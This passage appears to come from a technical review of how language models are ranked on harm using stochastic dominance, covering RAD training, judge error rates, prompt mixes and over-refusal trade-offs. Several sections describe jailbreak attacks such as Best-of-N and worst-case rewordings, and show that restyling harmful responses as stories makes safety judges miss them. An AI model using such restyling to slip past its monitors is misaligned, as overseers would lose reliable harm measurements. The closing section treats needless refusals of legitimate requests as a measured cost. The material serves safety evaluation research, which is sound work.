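The paper's strongest evidence for looking beyond the usual summary is a second experiment, which ranks 12 models on how well they follow 5,000 instructions from the MixInstruct dataset. It merges eight automatic metrics into one score, and most of the metrics compare the response with a reference text. On this score, Google's Flan-T5 ranks sixth by mean win rate, the measure behind some well-known leaderboards, but eleventh by first-order relative dominance and last by second-order. When ChatGPT judged the responses instead, Flan-T5 ranked last in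 the first order and eleventh in the second.

Nitsure and colleagues explain that the mean win rate counts wins and ignores how bad the losses are. This is a fair criticism of counting wins, but an average does reflect the size of losses. Whether ranking by average would have led to the same mistake depends on which of the paper's two formulas for the mean win rate produced the ranking, and the paper doesn't make this clear. One formula gives the share of other models with a lower average score. With a single merged score, ranking by that share is the same as ranking by average, so Flan-T5's sixth place would be a case of dominance correcting an average. The other formula gives the share of prompts on which a model does at least as well as every competitor. We can infer little about averages from that share.

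The paper uses the ChatGPT judgements as a check. Going by the published positions, the second-order ranking orders 9 of the 66 pairs of models differently from the ChatGPT-based ranking, and the mean win rate orders 16 differently. Five of those 16 pairs involve Flan-T5. But the ChatGPT-based ranking also uses second-order relative dominance, so some of the closer agreement may come from applying the same method on both sides.

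ChatGPT compared responses in pairs and judged either that one was better, that both were equally good or that both were equally bad. Each response's score rises by two points for a win, falls by two for a loss and doesn't change for either kind of tie. A response judged as bad as all the others therefore gets the same score as one judged as good as all the others. That may be acceptable for choosing a chatbot, but in a safety comparison it would hide the prompts on which every model fails badly.

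The resulting scores are even whole numbers, but the paper treats them as continuous because its proofs require it. Grades from 0 to 4, with most responses at 0, are still further from continuous.

### A comparison between two models

Most safety claims compare a new model with its predecessor. With only two models, the relative test reduces to whether the violation ratio is below one half, according to a footnote in the paper. One of the two models always has the lower ratio unless they tie exactly, so with enough data the test will rank one above the other no matter how badly the curves cross.

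One of the paper's own simulations shows that the test can prefer a distribution with a worse lower tail. The simulation draws scores, where higher is better, from two normal distributions, the first with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the second with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2. The second has the higher mean, but it is worse at every quantile in the bottom 31%, and its worst-share average is worse for every share up to about 70%. The test still calls the second distribution dominant because the second-order violation ratio is about 0.45, which is below the threshold of one half. The simulation counts this result as a success, and the test reaches it almost every time once the samples are large enough.

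This is a surprising definition of success for a test meant to reveal rare, severe failures. An evaluator worried about the worst responses would choose the first distribution, and strict second-order dominance would not rank either distribution above the other. The relative test doesn't protect against bad tails, although the name "relative second-order dominance" suggests that it does.

The paper also reports tests of almost dominance with limits of 8%, 25% and 40%. It ranks all 12 models but doesn't list the pairs that met each limit, so readers can't tell which claims of almost dominance the data support. Publishing that list would have required no extra work, because the software already computes every pair. The software completed all the tests for 12 models in 17.7 seconds on two processor cores, while the earlier package took nearly 16 minutes to run one of them with far fewer resamples.

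### Training a model towards dominance

Dominance can also be a goal in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses. People or other models then compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Finally, the chatbot learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version, called the reference model.

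In an ideal case, RLHF already produces dominance. Its exact solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that if the reward exactly measures how acceptable a response is, the trained model dominates the reference model in first order on every prompt, and hence on any fixed mixture of prompts. Better responses get larger multipliers, so the share of responses above any quality threshold cannot fall.

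For example, suppose the reward is minus the harm score, β is 1, and the reference model's responses are 90% harmless, 9% at severity 1 and 1% at severity 4. After training, the shares are 96.4%, 3.5% and 0.02%. Real training departs from this because reward models make mistakes, optimisation is imperfect, and the reward usually includes helpfulness, which can favour a harmful response.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one model to learn a reward for helpfulness and another to learn a cost for harmfulness. It then trains the chatbot to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that an average gives no guarantee about rare, severe harm. They replace the limit with a condition on the whole distribution of costs and call the resulting method Risk-sensitive Alignment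 via Dominance (RAD).

Write q_ref(r) and q_new(r) for the costs that a share r of the reference model's and the new model's responses exceed. The condition is

∫₀¹ max(q_ref(r) − q_new(r), 0) dr ≥ κ.

The integral is the total area where the new model is better, and κ is the smallest improvement allowed. A weighted version multiplies the gap at each rank by a weight, as in a spectral risk measure, so that training can concentrate on the worst responses.

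Each training step starts with two responses per prompt. The cost model scores them, and the software pools the costs and estimates the quantiles. To compute how much a small change in each quantile would affect the integral, it treats the integral as an optimal transport problem, which means moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement, and adds a smoothing term so that the result changes smoothly with the costs. Each response gets a bonus for low cost on top of its helpfulness reward, and the language model becomes more likely to give responses with a high total. The weight on the bonus rises while the condition fails and falls once it holds.

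### The condition does not require dominance

The integral includes only the area where the new model is better. The experiments set κ to 10, so a new model that lowers the cost by 11 across the best 95% of responses and raises it by 300 across the worst 5% would pass with a score of 10.45, even though its average cost rises by 4.55. The condition therefore permits a worse tail and even a worse average, whereas Safe RLHF would at least limit the average.

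In hypothesis-testing terms, satisfying the condition shows that the reference model doesn't dominate the new one, but not that the new model dominates the reference. To require dominance by the new model, training would have to limit the opposite integral, that of max(q_new(r) − q_ref(r), 0). If that integral is zero and κ is positive, the new model dominates the reference model in first order.

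Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their guarantee of a lower spectral risk measure. The guarantee subtracts κ but adds back the weighted area where the new model is worse, so it holds in full only if that area is zero. They say the area typically approaches zero near the end of training, but they don't report measurements of it.

The bonus indirectly discourages severe harm. In the unweighted version, ignoring the smoothing, a response's bonus is proportional to the share of quantiles that are at or above its cost and at which the new model is already better. Lower-cost responses therefore get a larger bonus. But a response whose cost is above the highest of those quantiles gets no bonus, whether it is slightly worse or catastrophic. In the example above, an increase of 300 in the worst 5% would have the same effect on training as an increase of 3,000.

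### Results on BeaverTails and HarmBench

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset. The reward and cost models were trained on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. Chittepu and colleagues trained seven versions of RAD with different weights, three times each, and compared them with Safe RLHF and with the fine-tuned reference model.

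On test prompts from BeaverTails, the cost model classified 55% of the reference model's responses as safe and 93% of Safe RLHF's. The table compares the seven versions with Safe RLHF. A positive reduction means RAD has the lower cost, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over the three runs. The paper's weighted figures include unstated constant factors, so they aren't comparable between rows. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful.

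| Weights in RAD | Safe responses | Reduction in average cost | Reduction in weighted cost | HarmBench: RAD less harmful / more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| Around the 90th percentile | 88% | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| Worst 10% only | 97% | −12.5 ± 2.8 | 56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34.2% / 28.9% |
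| Power | 96% | −3.5 ± 6.3 | 9.5 ± 8.7 | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 8.2 ± 11.0 | 22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0% / 19.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 5.7 ± 5.0 | 27.9 ± 15.0 | 24.7% / 25.5% |

The paper says that RAD models consistently give a higher proportion of safe responses than both baselines, but only five of the seven versions do so against Safe RLHF. The version with equal weights, which is the plain dominance condition, gives 92% safe responses and loses very slightly on HarmBench. The gains come from versions that put extra weight on the worst responses, so they are better evidence for that weighting than for dominance itself.

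Every version of RAD clearly beats the reference model. In HarmBench comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the RAD versions won 67% to 77% and lost 11% to 25%. But Safe RLHF also won 68% of its comparisons with the reference model and lost 11.5%, so these results don't distinguish RAD from Safe RLHF. RAD's advantages over Safe RLHF are smaller, and most are uncertain because each version was run only three times.

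The BeaverTails results have another weakness, because the cost model that judged the responses was also used to train the chatbots. HarmBench avoids this by using a different judge, but its verdicts record only which response was less harmful, not how harmful either was. A model could win most comparisons by small margins and lose a few by very large ones, and the verdicts would not show it.

Some of the extra safety reduced helpfulness. The versions that weight the 90th percentile, the worst 10% and the linear scale won fewer helpfulness comparisons against Safe RLHF. The other four were about as helpful as Safe RLHF, according to the reward model.

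### Do the cost curves cross?

The paper doesn't plot the cost distributions, but its averages show that at least one pair of them must cross. The version trained on the worst 10% has a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so it can't dominate Safe RLHF in either order. Its average cost over the worst 10% is lower, so Safe RLHF can't dominate it either. Both differences are several times larger than their variation between runs.

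The crossing may matter less than it seems. At least 93% of each model's responses count as safe, so the best 90% are all safe. Since RAD does better on the worst 10%, its higher average cost must come entirely from the best 90%. Safe RLHF has lower costs there, but only among responses that already count as safe.

An evaluator who regards all safe responses as equally harmless could set every cost below the safety cutoff to the cutoff value. Safe RLHF would then lose its advantage in average cost, and the RAD version might dominate it. The published figures don't show whether it does, because the curves could cross again among the worst 10%. Plotting the two exceedance curves above the cutoff would show whether they cross.

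None of the other versions shows a crossing as clearly. The power version has the same pattern of signs, but its difference in average cost is smaller than the variation between runs, and its difference in weighted cost is only slightly larger than that variation. The versions with lower estimated average and weighted costs than Safe RLHF may dominate it, but this has not been tested.

### Closely related work, and no test on frontier models

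Other recent papers look beyond the average without testing dominance. *SHARP* (2026) combines measures of bias, unfairness, ethical problems and false or misleading content into a cumulative risk score, then compares models by their mean score and the average of their worst 5% of scores. It finds that models with similar means can have very different tails. If the two averages rank a pair of models in opposite orders, neither model dominates in second order. If they agree, dominance could still fail because the order could reverse for another share, such as the worst 10%. *SHARP* also warns that a low score may reflect refusals or evasions instead of safe, useful responses.

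*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) comes closer to publishing a full curve. It tests fine-tuned models on 700 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and scores each response by the highest probability of harm that a classifier assigns it in any category. It reports the share of responses scoring above 0.4 and seven quantiles, from the 10th to the 99th percentile. Comparing models at each quantile gives a rough check for first-order dominance. But with 700 prompts, only about seven responses lie above the 99th percentile. The scores also measure the classifier's confidence that a response is harmful, not how severe the harm is or how likely the same prompt is to produce harm again.

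Akben and colleagues ran dominance tests on GPT-4o, then a widely used model, but they measured its skill at recognising emotions. Searches of preprints up to late 2026 found no other dominance test on harm scores, and none for a frontier model. Those searches did not cover the wider web or the news, and AI companies may have run such tests without publishing them. The published evidence about harm therefore comes from five open models released in 2023 and from experiments in training a 3-billion-parameter model, which did not include a dominance test.

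## Does a dominance result carry over to other prompts, judges and kinds of harm?

The experiments on toxicity and on RAD each used particular prompts, an automated judge and a single harm score. A developer who calls a model safer is usually also making a claim about untested prompts and about harms that the judge scored wrongly or not at all.

### Changing the mix of prompts

Suppose an evaluator sorts prompts into groups, such as ordinary questions and jailbreaks, and group g makes up a share w_g of all prompts. The pooled exceedance curve is then a weighted average of the groups' curves:

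S(t) = Σ_g w_g · S_g(t).

Each model's pooled curve is a weighted average of its group curves. If A's curve is nowhere above B's in any group, A's pooled curve is nowhere above B's either, whatever weights are applied to both models. If A's curve is also strictly lower at some point in a group with nonzero weight, A dominates B. The expected harm in excess of a threshold is also a weighted average across groups, so the same proof works for second-order dominance.

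Conversely, a model that is at least as good under every weighting of the groups must be at least as good in each group, because a weighting can put all its weight on one group. An evaluator who wants a claim to hold for any mix of groups therefore has to check each one.

Dominance on a pooled set of prompts does not guarantee dominance on other prompts. In a hypothetical example, a judge records only whether each response from two models, L and M, is severely harmful. On ordinary prompts, 0.1% of L's responses and 0.3% of M's are severely harmful. On adversarial prompts, the rates are 20% for L and 10% for M.

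| Adversarial share of prompts | Model L | Model M | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.31% | L |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.40% | L |
| 2% | 0.50% | 0.49% | M, barely |
| 5% | 1.10% | 0.79% | M |
| 100% | 20% | 10% | M |

L is safer overall only if adversarial prompts make up less than 1/51 of use, or about 2%. The limit is d/(d + e), where d is L's advantage on ordinary prompts (0.2 percentage points) and e is its disadvantage on adversarial ones (10 points). With graded scores, each severity threshold has its own limit. If L is better on ordinary prompts at every threshold, it dominates when the adversarial share is below the smallest limit.

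A benchmark of only harmful requests would favour M, a sample of everyday traffic would probably favour L, and both results would be correct. A developer could publish the 2% limit with the comparison so that companies could apply it to their own users, whether those are in-house accountants or the public.

The guarantee covers only the groups that the evaluator tested. In the worst case, A always gives the most harmful response to untested prompts and B never gives a harmful one. If A leads B by δ at some severity on the tested prompts, it then stays ahead at that severity only if untested prompts make up less than δ/(1 + δ) of use. In the four-model table, D leads A at severity 4 by 3 responses in 10,000, so the order could reverse if untested prompts made up 0.03% of use.

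The two models must also be compared on the same mix of prompts. Suppose model A gives severely harmful responses to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 10% of adversarial ones, while model B does so for 0.3% and 20%. Model A is better on both kinds of prompt. But if adversarial prompts make up 5% of model A's use and only 1% of model B's, model A's overall rate is 0.60% and model B's is 0.50%. Incident counts after release can therefore make the safer model look less safe.

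### Attackers who choose prompts after seeing the model

An attacker who has tried both L and M will use adversarial prompts, and will prefer L because it complies twice as often. The 2% limit doesn't matter to this attacker. For an evaluator who mainly fears deliberate misuse, M is safer no matter how rare that misuse is.

Lower average risk across the adversarial group isn't enough either. A model that always responds harmfully to one of 100 jailbreaks and never to the other 99 has a lower average than a model that responds harmfully to each one 5% of the time, but an attacker who finds that one jailbreak succeeds every time.

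Showing that A is at least as safe as B against attackers who choose their prompts requires comparing the models prompt by prompt. If A's risk is no higher than B's on every prompt an attacker could write, then whatever prompt works best on A works at least as well on B. The same holds for a series of attempts, provided the attacker learns only whether each one succeeded, because the sequence of prompts the attacker would use against A is at least as likely to succeed against B. It may not hold for attackers who read the refusals, because A's refusals could reveal more than B's about how to get past them.

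No evaluator can test every prompt, and rewording a prompt changes the risk so much that a fixed list of prompts can give a misleading ranking of models. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4's risk was nearly 30,000 times lower than Llama-3.1-8B's, but that the two models' risks were practically the same under each model's worst rewording.

### When the judge makes mistakes

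Suppose a judge scores a response with true harm h above s with probability g_s(h), and that this probability is the same for both models and never falls as h rises. The judge may still misjudge any single response, but more harmful responses tend to get higher scores. The share of A's responses that score above s is E[g_s(H_A)], where H_A is the true harm of a response from A, and H_B is defined likewise for B. Since g_s never decreases, first-order dominance of A over B in true harm implies that E[g_s(H_A)] ≤ E[g_s(H_B)] for every s, so A's responses are no more likely than B's to score above any threshold.

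The reverse inference, from dominance in a judge's scores to true dominance, fails. If the judge's errors were independent Laplace noise of scale 1, model A in the four-model table would dominate model B in the scores, even though their true curves cross. The earlier result about background noise applies here, with the judge's errors as the noise.

A capped scale has the same effect without any randomness. If the judge's scale stopped at severity 2, A would have 300 responses above 0 and B would have 600, while both would have 100 above 1. A would appear to dominate, but its 30 worst responses would have been recorded as 2s. Angell and colleagues used a judge whose maximum score is 1. A fully usable phishing email can get that score, and a response that would do much more damage can't score higher.

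A cap can also hide second-order dominance. C dominates B in the four-model table, but if the scale stops at 2, the areas beyond severity 1 become 102 for C and 100 for B.

For a yes-or-no judge, let f be the share of harmless responses it flags and m the share of harmful ones it misses. A model with a true harmful rate p gets a measured rate of

f + (1 − f − m)·p.

If the judge's false-positive rate f and miss rate m are the same for both models and add up to less than 1, the models keep their order, but the gap between them shrinks. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four openly available safety judges on 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful. One of them, published with HarmBench, missed 12% of the harmful responses and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. At those error rates, true harmful-response rates of 3% and 6% become measured rates of 24% and 26%. By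 the earlier formula for 80% power, detecting the difference would take about 5,900 responses per model instead of about 590.

Errors that depend on a model's style are more dangerous. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses as stories. People's labels for the rewritten responses completely matched the original labels, but the HarmBench judge now missed 36% of the harmful responses and flagged 14% of the harmless ones. The miss rate of another judge, ShieldGemma, rose from 50% to 70%, while LLaMA Guard's hardly changed, so the size of the problem depends on the judge.

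Suppose two models both give harmful responses 10% of the time, but the first writes plainly and the second tells stories. With the HarmBench judge's error rates, the first model's measured rate would be 28.6% and the second's 19.0%. The second model would look safer until its true rate passed 29%, nearly three times the first's. The error rates are rough because they come from only 50 responses of each kind, but the direction of the bias is clear.

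*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds similar problems on a larger scale. It ran several kinds of attack on four open models and kept the responses that an automated judge flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these on a five-point scale and rated only 1,437, or 22%, as harmful. (One sentence in the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong labels.) Angell and colleagues used the same judge, which was fine-tuned for StrongREJECT, with nearly the same cutoff.

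This makes any count of prompts that fail at least once in 10,000 samples less reliable. If a prompt has a single flagged response and the 22% figure applies, that response is probably a false alarm. With ten flagged responses and independent errors, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to about 92%. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. In one of its comparisons, Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

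The paper then tested four other judges on a balanced subset of these labelled responses. On requests without any jailbreak, the HarmBench judge correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. This shows that one judge can make different errors on different models, which breaks the guarantee for true dominance. The figures don't measure how accurate judges are over a whole evaluation, because the set leaves out every response that the StrongREJECT judge had passed as safe, including most plain refusals.

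Adding more judges doesn't solve this. On several kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong. A better remedy is for people to label a sample of each model's responses, including some that the judge passed. The evaluator can then estimate f and m separately for each model and solve the formula for p. In the storytelling example, this gives (28.6 − 22)/0.66 and (19 − 14)/0.50, both 10%. Graded scores would need this correction at every severity, and severe responses are usually too rare to supply many labels.

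A hospital and a school may want different definitions of harm, but repeating the dominance test with new instructions for the same judge may not show whether the result holds under both. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) finds that safety judges mostly keep to their own boundary between safe and unsafe even when instructed to use another. If the result stays the same after the instructions change, it may only be because the judge did not apply them.

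### Several harms at once

Comparing models on each harm separately can miss how often two harms occur in the same response. Suppose we record whether each response reveals a person's home address and whether it encourages violence against that person. Out of 1,000 responses each, hypothetical model P gives nine that do both, and hypothetical model Q gives ten that only reveal the address and ten that only encourage violence.

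P produces each harm less often than Q does, at a rate of 0.9% against 1%. Evaluators who assign a penalty to each harm and add up the penalties will prefer P. But someone who mainly fears the two harms occurring together will prefer Q, which never produces both at once.

Joint dominance requires agreement from every evaluator whose penalty never falls when any of the harms gets worse. By a theorem in Shaked and Shanthikumar's textbook *Stochastic Orders*, A is at least as good as B in this sense exactly when we can pair A's responses with B's so that each of A's is no worse than its partner on any harm. P fails this test because nine of its responses are harmful in both ways, and Q has no equally bad responses to pair with them.

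Checking joint dominance directly becomes impractical as the number of harms grows. With two yes-or-no harms, the evaluator has to compare four probabilities: each harm, both together, and at least one. With six, the number exceeds 7.8 million. Definitions of joint dominance also vary. Ma, Liu and Zhuang (2025) note that points in several dimensions have no canonical order, and they propose different first-order and second-order criteria based on a multivariate version of quantiles.

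Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, use the matching itself as the test. Suppose a response from A with harm scores x₁, …, x_d is matched with one from B with scores y₁, …, y_d. The violation in that pair is

Σᵢ h(xᵢ − yᵢ),

where h is zero if A's score is no higher and positive if it is. (Their version treats higher scores as better, so the signs here are reversed.) Among all possible matchings, the method looks for the one with the smallest total violation. If that total is zero, A is at least as good as B on every harm jointly.

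When dominance fails, a violation ratio measures how badly. It divides the smallest total violation that any pairing of the two models' responses can give by the smallest total when differences in either direction count. For a single harm and squared differences, this is the ratio of del Barrio and colleagues. With squared differences, P's smallest total violation against Q is 9, because each response with both harms is worse than its best available partner on one harm. The denominator is 20, so the ratio is 45%. If the evaluator tested each harm separately, both ratios would be zero.

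The best matching becomes much harder to estimate from samples as the number of harms grows. With n responses and d scores per response, the error generally shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), so for nine scores, halving it takes 512 times as many responses. Rioux and colleagues therefore add a penalty for matchings that depart from random pairing. The penalty makes the matching less exact, but the error then shrinks at the usual rate, in proportion to n^(−1/2). They prove that the resulting ratio is approximately normal in large samples and that the bootstrap estimates its spread correctly. The test and the ranking of many models then work as they do for Nitsure and colleagues, with this ratio in place of theirs.

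The proof requires a smooth h, so the language-model experiment uses h(z) = log(1 + e^(0.2z)). This function is positive even when A is better, so strict dominance no longer gives a ratio of zero. For scores between 0 and 1, h is also almost a straight line. If it were exactly straight, every matching would have the same total, which would depend only on the models' average scores. On such scores, the ratio would therefore stay near one half for every pair, and a ranking based on it would mostly order models by their average scores.

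Rioux and colleagues used the same 12 models and MixInstruct data as the ranking that put Flan-T5 near the bottom, with nine automatic quality metrics and between 100 and 5,000 responses per model. Their ranking agreed better with one based on ChatGPT's judgements than did rankings from two methods that first merge the nine metrics into one score. Merging by percentiles, as Nitsure and colleagues did, agreed almost as well. The other method, which scores each response by its position in the estimated joint distribution of all nine metrics, needed many more responses.

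Merging metrics by percentiles keeps some information about how they depend on each other. It combines each response's scores before comparing models, so a response that is bad on several metrics still gets a worse merged score than one that is bad on a single metric. Rioux and colleagues suggest that their method does better because it captures this dependence and merging ignores it, but the claim about merging is too strong. Merging does fix one trade-off between the metrics for every evaluator. Joint dominance implies dominance on any merged score that never improves when a metric gets worse, but dominance on one merged score doesn't imply joint dominance. Their experiment uses metrics of quality, so it doesn't show how often harms coincide or how often joint dominance holds between real models.

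### A model that refuses everything

If models are compared only on harm, no model can beat one that refuses every request. The labelling scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives an explicit refusal the lowest harm level, so a model that always refuses has an exceedance curve of zero throughout. It dominates every model that ever responds harmfully, even though nobody would want to use it.

Usefulness can be added as a second dimension, with its sign reversed so that higher still means worse. The refusing model then no longer dominates any model that is sometimes useful, because joint dominance requires it to be at least as good on usefulness. But most other pairs can no longer be ranked either. If one model is less harmful on average and the other is more useful on average, neither can dominate, even if one difference is large and the other tiny. Developers often face this trade-off. For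 instance, some versions of RAD had safer responses than Safe RLHF but lost more comparisons on helpfulness.

Suppose a test contains 9,900 legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones. A cautious model refuses 495 of the legitimate requests and responds harmfully to two of the harmful ones. A more permissive model refuses 99 and responds harmfully to three. The cautious model gives one fewer harmful response but 396 more needless refusals, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a harmful response is more than 396 times as bad as a needless refusal. Publishing this figure, like publishing the break-even cost ratio, lets readers decide for themselves which model is better.

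An evaluator can also require a minimum level of usefulness, such as refusing at most 3% of legitimate requests, and compare harm only among the models that meet it. This would exclude the cautious model, which refuses 5%. A small change in the minimum can change which model wins, so the evaluator should set it before seeing the results.

Usefulness should count only on legitimate requests, because refusing a harmful one is the right response. Needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests then occur on different prompts, so the evaluator can check dominance separately for each kind of request, which is much simpler than a joint test. The scale for legitimate requests still has to account for harm from refusals. A person who asks how to stop heavy bleeding may be worse off with a refusal than with a rude answer, but a scale that scores every refusal as harmless would rank the refusal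 as safer.
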